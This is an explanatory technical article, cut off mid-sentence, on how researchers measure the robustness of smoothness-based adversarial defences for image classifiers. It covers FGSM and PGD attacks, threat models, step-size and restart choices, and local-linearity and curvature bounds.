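# Judging smoothness-based adversarial defences by their accuracy under FGSM and PGD

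## What a defence claims and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks fail on such inputs, and they have proposed many defences. Smoothness-based defences train or constrain a classifier so that its output changes little, or at least predictably, when the image changes slightly.

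Researchers usually score such a defence by running two attacks against it: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. Robust accuracy, which some papers call residual or adversarial accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after a decade of work no network comes near the robustness of human vision.

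### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a shorter one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns these into ten scores called logits, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of true class $y$ is

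$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

If the network gives the right class a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11. At 10% it is about 2.3.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, and the tool for that is the input gradient: the derivative of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input values. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one value rose a little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits, and their formula rearranges to

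$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

A small step in this direction lowers the correct class's logit and raises each other logit in proportion to its class's current probability.

The loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong label. With ten classes, a loss below about 0.69 means that the right class has more than half the probability, so the predicted label is correct. Above about 2.3, the label must be wrong. Between these values, the label depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability.

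"Smooth" here can mean that the loss has a small slope or that it has small curvature. With a small slope, the input gradient is small, so the loss climbs slowly as the image changes. With small curvature, the input gradient hardly changes, so the loss near the image resembles a tilted plane. Neither property implies the other. A plane has no curvature but can be so steep that a tiny change to the image flips the label. The loss can also be level at the image and rise sharply a short distance away, so a small slope protects the image only if it holds across the whole region the attacker can reach. A loss that is level at the image but steep nearby can also mislead an evaluation, because the gradient at the image gives an attack no direction to follow, which is one form of gradient masking.

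### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks every defence paper to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One scientific reason is that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could.

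Most of this literature uses untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat.

The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, and can compute input gradients. Few real attackers know so much. The US standards agency NIST (2025) concedes that this is a very strong assumption and says the main reason for it is to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should never count on the method itself staying secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

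The attacker's capabilities are defined by a budget, written epsilon ($\epsilon$), that limits how far the attacker may move the image. A norm measures this distance by turning the perturbation into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

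*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses this budget for its L-infinity rankings on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for L2. The two numbers are not comparable, and a network can do well under one norm and badly under the other. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only about 2.3/255, but the attacker can instead move a single value by 127/255.

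An attack refutes a claim only if it stays inside the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with an L-infinity change of 0.1 reveals something useful about the system but does not refute the claim. They admit that such limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. They justify the practice by arguing that a model which fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

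### Adversarial training, the baseline

Researchers compare most smoothness-based defences with adversarial training, which means training the network on images that an attack has just perturbed, under their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this with FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

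$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" approximated it on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. It also takes more computing time, because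 every training update includes an attack. NIST nonetheless lists adversarial training among the few kinds of defence that have held up against stronger attacks.

### True robust accuracy and why attacks only bound it

True robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst perturbation the threat model allows. For $N$ test images and a classifier $f$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N} \, \#\big\{ i : f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \big\}.$$

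An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly everywhere within the budget, including at the unperturbed image. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. The measure takes the worst case around each image but then averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% at some budget gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, some of which may fail under a far smaller change.

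Checking every permitted version of even one image is infeasible. If each of 3,072 values can take 17 settings, from eight steps down to eight steps up, there are roughly $10^{3780}$ combinations, and the network also accepts values in between. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. An attacker doesn't have to rely on chance, because they can use the gradient to find changes that increase the network's loss.

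Exact methods that reason about the network's structure can settle the question for small networks. But Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the worst-case computation time of complete methods grows exponentially with network size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports practical difficulty with networks of more than a few million neurons. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard cases as often infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation.

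So researchers attack instead. When an attack finds a perturbation within the budget that changes a correct label, the image is certainly not robust, and the perturbed image is the proof. When it finds none, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. The images that survive an attack thus include all the truly robust ones and possibly others, which makes accuracy under attack an upper bound:

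$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that a stronger attack can only bring the bound closer to the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later tested the released version with AutoAttack, their fixed suite of four attacks, and found 44.04%. The network was essentially the same throughout, so the differences come almost entirely from the search for adversarial examples. The lowest figure is the best estimate of the network's robustness, though even that may be too high.

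In most papers on attacks and defences, "empirical robust accuracy" would mean an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses the term for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is a lower bound.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,000 of the 10,000 clean images in a test set, for a clean accuracy of 90%. A first attack makes it mislabel 3,500 of those 9,000, which leaves 5,500 correct, or 55%. A second attack makes it mislabel 400 of the remaining 5,500, which leaves 5,100 correct, so the robust accuracy to report is 51%.

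The second attack may be weaker than the first. Suppose that on its own it flips 3,000 images, including the 400 new ones and 2,600 that the first attack also flipped, leaving 60% accuracy. Reporting the lower of the two attacks' accuracies would give 55%, even though the second attack shows that 400 more images are vulnerable. The threat model lets the attacker try both methods on every image and keep whichever works, so the evaluation should take the worst result for each image before averaging, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

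Calculating robust accuracy over only the images that the classifier got right before the attack also inflates the figure. The 5,100 images it still gets right under attack are 56.7% of those 9,000, but robust accuracy is their share of all 10,000, which is 51%.

Accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to accuracy under all the attacks combined. For one of the better defences that Croce and Hein tested, the best single attack left 59.54% accuracy and all four together left 59.53%. The gap was larger for a defence by Xiao and colleagues, where the four attacks separately left 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and the per-image worst case was 18.50%. The clean accuracy was also 79.28%, so the first of these attacks had not flipped any images, and anyone who had run it alone would have concluded that the defence was perfect.

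### Refuting a claim and establishing one

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while the attacker has to find only one that does. In the example above, a team that had published 55% as the network's robust accuracy would have to withdraw that figure after the second attack. The evidence would be 400 perturbed images, which anyone could check by measuring the perturbations and running the classifier once on each image. The way the attacker found them and the number of other attacks that had failed would not matter.

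A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe that high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a standard evaluation cannot show which. Even a sound attack may stop too early. Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD can cause an image to be misclassified, it usually needs fewer than ten steps, but that some images take thousands. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against relatively weak attackers and then fell to more powerful ones.

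A failed attack is evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the attack finds a damaging perturbation when one exists. FGSM and PGD use only the input gradient to search for one, so their reliability depends on the shape of the loss around each image. A smoothness-based defence aims to change that shape.

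## How FGSM and PGD search for a damaging perturbation

FGSM computes the input gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step as large as the budget allows. PGD takes several shorter steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

### One step: FGSM

Write $g$ for the input gradient at the original image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

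$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by maximising this approximation instead of the loss itself. An L-infinity budget limits each colour value separately, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = \epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. The product is then $\epsilon|g_i|$ in both cases, so the best perturbation and its predicted gain in loss are

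$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

The sum of absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, is the L1 norm of the gradient. FGSM moves a colour value by the full $\epsilon$ even where the gradient is tiny. An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so the best step follows the gradient, and the predicted gain is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$.

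Small effects add up over thousands of inputs. Suppose each of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. At a budget of 8/255, the predicted increase in loss is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.96, which would cut the correct class's probability from 90% to about 34%. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and the loss would typically change by only about 0.017 in either direction.

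The approximation is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has two inputs and two classes, and call the correct class's score minus the other's the margin. The label is right as long as the margin is positive. Let the margin be 0.5 at the original input, with weights (3, −1), so that it rises by 3 per unit of the first input and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The loss rises as the margin falls, so FGSM lowers the first input by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this reduces the margin by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, leaving 0.1, so the label stays correct. With $\epsilon = 0.125$, the margin falls to zero, and any larger $\epsilon$ flips the label. Following the gradient itself, scaled so that neither input changes by more than 0.1, would move the second input by only 0.033 and reduce the margin by 0.33.

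No other perturbation of the same size can reduce a linear margin more, so this classifier is provably robust at this input for every budget below 0.125. Goodfellow and colleagues give a larger example, a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM at a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and no attack within that budget could have raised the loss further.

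Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM gives no such guarantee for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was intended to demonstrate how linear networks are, not as a strong test of robustness.

### Many steps: PGD

If the loss curves, the gradient at the original image soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the FGSM step, computing a fresh gradient each time and changing every colour value by only 1/255. At a budget of 8/255 they took ten steps, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the repeated version did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

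PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is nearly the same method with a random starting point. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)) \big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, which amounts to climbing the loss. For one image, a careful version runs as follows:

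1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ to each colour value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, reset it to the nearest permitted value, and do the same if it has left the valid range for colours.
5. Repeat from 2 for a set number of steps, keeping the most damaging image found so far.
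6. Restart from a new random point, and keep the worst result over all the runs.

With a budget of 8/255, for example, a colour value that began at 120 and has stepped to 130 goes back to 128. One that began at 252 can rise only to 255.

Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries do not check during the attack whether the network already mislabels the image. A run could therefore in principle reach an adversarial example, move away from it and report a failure.

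A loss with a single input shows how the two attacks differ. Suppose that moving a distance $d$ from the original input increases the loss by $d - 10d^2$, and that the budget is 0.1. The slope is $1 - 20d$, so the increase peaks at $d = 0.05$, where it is 0.025. At $d = 0$ the slope is 1, so the linear approximation gives an increase of 0.1 at the edge of the budget. FGSM moves straight to that edge, where the actual increase is $0.1 - 10(0.1)^2 = 0$.

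PGD, started from zero with a step size of 0.02, does much better:

| Step | $d$ | Slope at $d$ | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.2 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

From there it alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 for as long as it runs, so it never reaches the peak, though it gets 96% of the available gain.

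The sign operation causes the overshoot. An ordinary gradient step shrinks as the slope shrinks, but a signed step stays the same length whatever the slope. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrite a signed step as an ordinary gradient step with an effective step size of $\alpha/|g_i|$ for input $i$. This step size grows without limit as the attack nears a peak, when it would need to shrink for the attack to converge. They also report that in transfer attacks, where the attacker computes gradients on one network and tests the images on another, the success rate of the repeated FGSM step fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. Because these were transfer attacks, the drop doesn't show that extra steps weaken a white-box attack.

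### Step size, step count and restarts

The step size sets how finely PGD can search and how far it can travel. In the one-input example, with a step of 0.08, the attack bounces between $d = 0.08$, where the gain is 0.016, and its starting point, where the gain is zero. If the run stops after an even number of steps and reports only its last point, it appears to have gained nothing. With a step of 0.001, the attack moves too slowly, reaching only $d = 0.01$ after ten steps, for a gain of 0.009.

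Step size times step count must therefore at least equal the budget. With a random start, it should be about twice the budget, since an input may start at one edge of its range when its best value is at the other. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which used tabular cybersecurity data and budgets of up to 0.30, ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM when PGD's step size was 0.01 and became stronger only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper attributes this to the way the data were scaled, but most of it seems to be due to the short distance PGD could move. Ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.1, while FGSM can cover the whole 0.30 in one step.

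Steps that are too large also weaken the attack. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tested three step sizes with ten steps at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01, 57.6% with steps of 0.03 and 40.1% with steps of 0.05. At twice the budget, steps of 0.03 did best. These were transfer attacks too, but the results support the common practice of setting the step size as a fraction of the budget.

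A common step size is a quarter of the budget, $\epsilon/4$. Croce and Hein compared steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$ on 43 defended networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of each move into the next. Steps of $\epsilon/4$ with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. No fixed step size was best on every network, so later attacks adjust it automatically. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD five times with $\epsilon/4$ and five times with $\epsilon/10$, then keeps the worst point from those ten runs and a one-step attack.

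More steps help only until the loss stops rising. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, so a large step count is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. They estimate that white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million.

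A levelled-off loss during PGD is not evidence that a network is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, and adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had average loss curves that looked similar.

Restarts matter when the loss has several peaks, because a single run climbs only the peak its starting point leads to. If 1% of starting points lead to an adversarial example, ten random starts will all miss it 90% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it 37% of the time. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts have worked well in earlier studies. Fewer may be enough for ranking models. "Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation" ordered 20 image encoders almost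 identically with one start and with five, although a stable ranking doesn't mean the accuracies are right.

Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and restarts separately when attacking their adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. With twenty runs, it was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps, which is 3.9 percentage points lower than with a single run of 40 steps.

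For some other defences the same settings decide the whole result. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two cheap defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. Logit squeezing keeps the logits small, and clean logit pairing keeps the logits of different images similar. The test used MNIST at the same budget of 0.3, with step sizes of 0.01 and about 0.2:

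| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 short steps, 1 start | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 long steps, 1 start | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 long steps, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

The settings in the top row were the usual defaults for MNIST at the time. An evaluation using only those settings would have put logit squeezing's robust accuracy at 70.6%, when the true figure is at most 5.0%. The strongest attack used up to two million gradient computations per image.

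### Detecting cycles

A PGD run that alternates between two points, as in the one-input example, gains nothing from further steps. Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each point in a run depends only on the one before it, so if a perturbation recurs exactly, the run will repeat the same loop forever. It will never change the label, because no point in the loop did so the first time.

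Their version of PGD computes a hash of the perturbation after every step. The hash is a short code that takes little memory to store and little time to compare. The attack stops as soon as the network mislabels the image or a hash recurs. In the one-input example, it would stop at step 4, when $d$ returns to 0.04.

That example has its peak inside the allowed region, but on real images Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary. They suggest that the loss is often still rising towards a peak outside the region. Each step then moves the image out of the region, the projection brings it back, and the run can end up alternating between two boundary points on either side of the one with the highest loss.

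They tested the rule on twelve defended networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. The rule did not change robust accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut the number of PGD steps for the whole test set by 96%, from 5.97 million to 0.22 million. Half of the images that survived the attack on that network triggered the rule within 33 steps. The rule cut steps by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet networks and by 42% on the fifth. On two CIFAR-100 networks it cut them by less than 2%, because most surviving images did not enter a cycle within the limit.

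Doldo and colleagues also tried restarting from a random point whenever they detected a cycle, since a different starting point might still lead to an adversarial example. With a total of 500 steps per image, restarting lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR networks.

### Whether PGD is the strongest first-order attack

First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as any such attack can be. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the allowed region, but for each image and network the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

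If all the peaks that PGD can reach are about equally high, it hardly matters which one a run finds. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. They acknowledged that their experiment could not rule out isolated peaks with much higher loss. However, if even 3 in 100,000 starting points had led to such a peak, the experiment would have had about a 95% chance of finding one. The larger limitation is that the experiments supporting the conjecture covered only a few images and particular networks.

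*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) later found exceptions by combining gradient steps with provable bounds on a network's output. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, this attack achieved an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. From loss distributions over 100,000 starts, the paper concludes that PGD is "not the ultimate first-order adversary". The bounds provide more information than a gradient at a single point, so the result may not refute the conjecture as worded. But it shows that PGD had missed damaging perturbations on the kind of network for which the conjecture seemed best supported.

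Mosbach and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points do not always reach similar losses. They ran PGD 10,000 times on individual images against the network trained with clean logit pairing, and for some images it reached a high loss only from a good starting point. Plots of the loss around test images showed many local peaks for the networks trained with logit penalties. A defence can change how reliably PGD works, so evidence from adversarially trained networks does not automatically apply to other defences.

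Theory gives only limited reassurance that PGD finds the most damaging perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD with ordinary gradient steps ends close to a local optimum if the perturbation budget and the steps are small and the network is wide enough. The required width grows with the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which for a CIFAR-10 image is roughly half a billion units, up to a constant factor. Even then, the loss at a local optimum may be far below the highest loss in the region.

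More direct evidence comes from networks small enough for an exact solver to analyse. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used one to find the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, then checked which of the vulnerable images PGD had missed. PGD was very successful when a perturbation much smaller than the budget was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the smallest damaging perturbation approached the budget. According to the paper, if training pushed most adversarial examples to just inside the budget, the network would look robust under PGD and still be vulnerable.

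## Why a smooth loss makes gradient attacks a good test

FGSM finds the perturbation that maximises a linear approximation of the loss. How far it falls short of the true worst case depends on how inaccurate that approximation is within the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) gives a way to measure this inaccuracy.

### The local linearity measure

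With $g$ again standing for the input gradient at the image $x$, the linear approximation is $L(x) + g \cdot \delta$. Qin and colleagues take its largest error over all permitted perturbations:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g \cdot \delta \big|.$$

$\gamma$ is called the local linearity measure, although a larger value means a less linear loss. It has the same units as the loss and is zero if the loss is linear throughout the permitted region. It also grows with the budget $\epsilon$. For a quadratic loss, doubling $\epsilon$ quadruples $\gamma$ but only doubles the gain that FGSM predicts.

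A short argument turns $\gamma$ into a limit on FGSM's shortfall. Let $\delta_F$ be the FGSM perturbation and $\delta^*$ the most damaging one. Then

$$L(x+\delta^*) \;\le\; L(x) + g\cdot\delta^* + \gamma \;\le\; L(x) + g\cdot\delta_F + \gamma \;\le\; L(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma.$$

The outer two steps hold because the approximation is off by at most $\gamma$ at any permitted point. The middle step holds because FGSM chooses the perturbation with the largest $g \cdot \delta$. The worst-case loss, and therefore any loss PGD reaches, exceeds the loss FGSM reaches by at most $2\gamma$.

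Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the correct class has a probability of 67% after an FGSM attack, which corresponds to a loss of 0.4. The worst-case loss is then at most 0.6, so the probability of the correct class is always at least 55% and no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. If $\gamma$ is 10, the worst-case loss could be as high as 20.4, so we can infer almost nothing about the worst case from the FGSM result.

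The bound can be very loose. For the earlier one-input loss, $d - 10d^2$ with a budget of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.2, but the actual shortfall is 0.025.

A low $\gamma$ is enough to make FGSM nearly optimal, but FGSM can also be exactly optimal when $\gamma$ is large. For example, an attacker might be able to push the margin of a two-class linear classifier from 3 down to −3. The cross-entropy loss then rises from 0.05 to 3.05, but the linear approximation predicts a rise of only 0.28, so $\gamma$ is about 2.7. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation, as it does for any linear classifier.

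In that example, all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy function, not the classifier. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is at most 1/2. The curvature of the loss with respect to the image therefore depends mostly on how steeply and how unevenly the logits change with the image.

### How slope limits the damage

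A low $\gamma$ makes the attack accurate, but the amount of damage also depends on the slope. Qin and colleagues prove that a permitted perturbation changes the loss by at most $|g \cdot \delta| + \gamma$. Under an L-infinity budget, the first term is at most $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the gain FGSM predicts. So

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\le\; \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma.$$

For example, suppose each of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. At a budget of 8/255, the predicted gain is about 0.096, so no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by more than 0.196. If the correct class starts with a probability of 90%, it keeps at least 74%. FGSM would fail on this image because no attack within the budget could succeed.

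With the cross-entropy loss, a low $\gamma$ also limits the slope. Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, Qin and colleagues show that

$$|g\cdot\delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p_y}\,(\gamma + e)},$$

where $p_y$ is the correct class's probability and $e$ is the size of the approximation's error. If $e$ is negligible, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $p_y$ is 90%, the slope term is at most 0.47. The loss can then reach at most about 0.68, just under the 0.69 needed to flip a label. The cross-entropy is nearly flat when the network is confident and correct, so it has to bend upwards before the label can change. A confident prediction that a small perturbation can flip therefore comes with a high $\gamma$. The weak point is $e$, which nobody has bounded for real networks.

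Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear and argued that this is what makes the network robust. These claims seem to conflict, but the first is mainly about how the network's outputs respond to the image, and the second is about the loss. The linear classifier above has perfectly linear logits that are steep enough to be dangerous, yet its loss is strongly curved.

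### Why a low slope at the image is not enough

Suppose that moving a distance $d$ from the image raises the loss by $50d^2$, and that the budget is 0.1. The slope is $100d$, which is zero at the image, so FGSM has no direction to follow and does not raise the loss. At $d = 0.1$, however, the loss is 0.5 higher. If it started at 0.3, it ends at 0.8, and the correct class's probability falls from 74% to 45%, which flips the label if there are only two classes.

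PGD with a random start would succeed here. The gradient points outwards everywhere except at the image, so four steps of $\epsilon/4$ are enough to reach the edge. But if the loss were flat up to $d = 0.09$ and rose only beyond it, a run that started on the flat part would also fail to increase the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training a network to have small gradients can give a false sense of security for this reason. The gradient can also vanish for purely numerical reasons.

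Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, state that if the slope of the loss never exceeds some constant across the whole permitted region, the loss can rise by at most that constant times the budget. For the loss $50d^2$, the steepest slope within the budget is 10, so the limit is 1, twice the actual rise.

In practice, Finlay and colleagues estimated the steepest slope from the gradients at the test images alone, which can only underestimate it. They compared these estimates with the median L2 distance at which an attack changed the label, for four CIFAR-10 networks:

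| Training | Largest gradient norm at a test image | Median distance to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 35.8 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, one L2 gradient step | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus a slope penalty and a bounded output layer | 9.2 | 0.56 |

The ranking is as expected, but the gradient norm and the distance do not change in proportion. Between the second and third rows, the gradient norm falls by 10% while the distance grows by two-thirds. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with L2 steps had a larger maximum gradient than the one trained with FGSM (44.8 against 34.6), but its median distance was also slightly larger. The slope at the images evidently explains only part of the differences in distance.

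### How curvature brings the wrong label closer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how curvature affects the fooling distance, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They consider two classes and measure distance with the L2 norm. Let $c$ be how much the loss must rise to change the label. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most.

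They assume that the loss near the image is quadratic. A perturbation of length $r$ can then raise it by at most $\|g\|r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ gives a lower bound on the fooling distance $r^*$:

$$r^* \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

A perturbation along the direction of greatest curvature, $u$, gives an upper bound. Its formula is the same as the lower bound's, but with $|g \cdot u|$ in place of $\|g\|$, so the two bounds coincide if the gradient $g$ points along $u$. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between the gradient and $u$ averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. It would be about 0.02 for random directions.

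With a gradient norm of 1, a loss gap $c$ of 1 and a cosine of 0.90, the bounds are:

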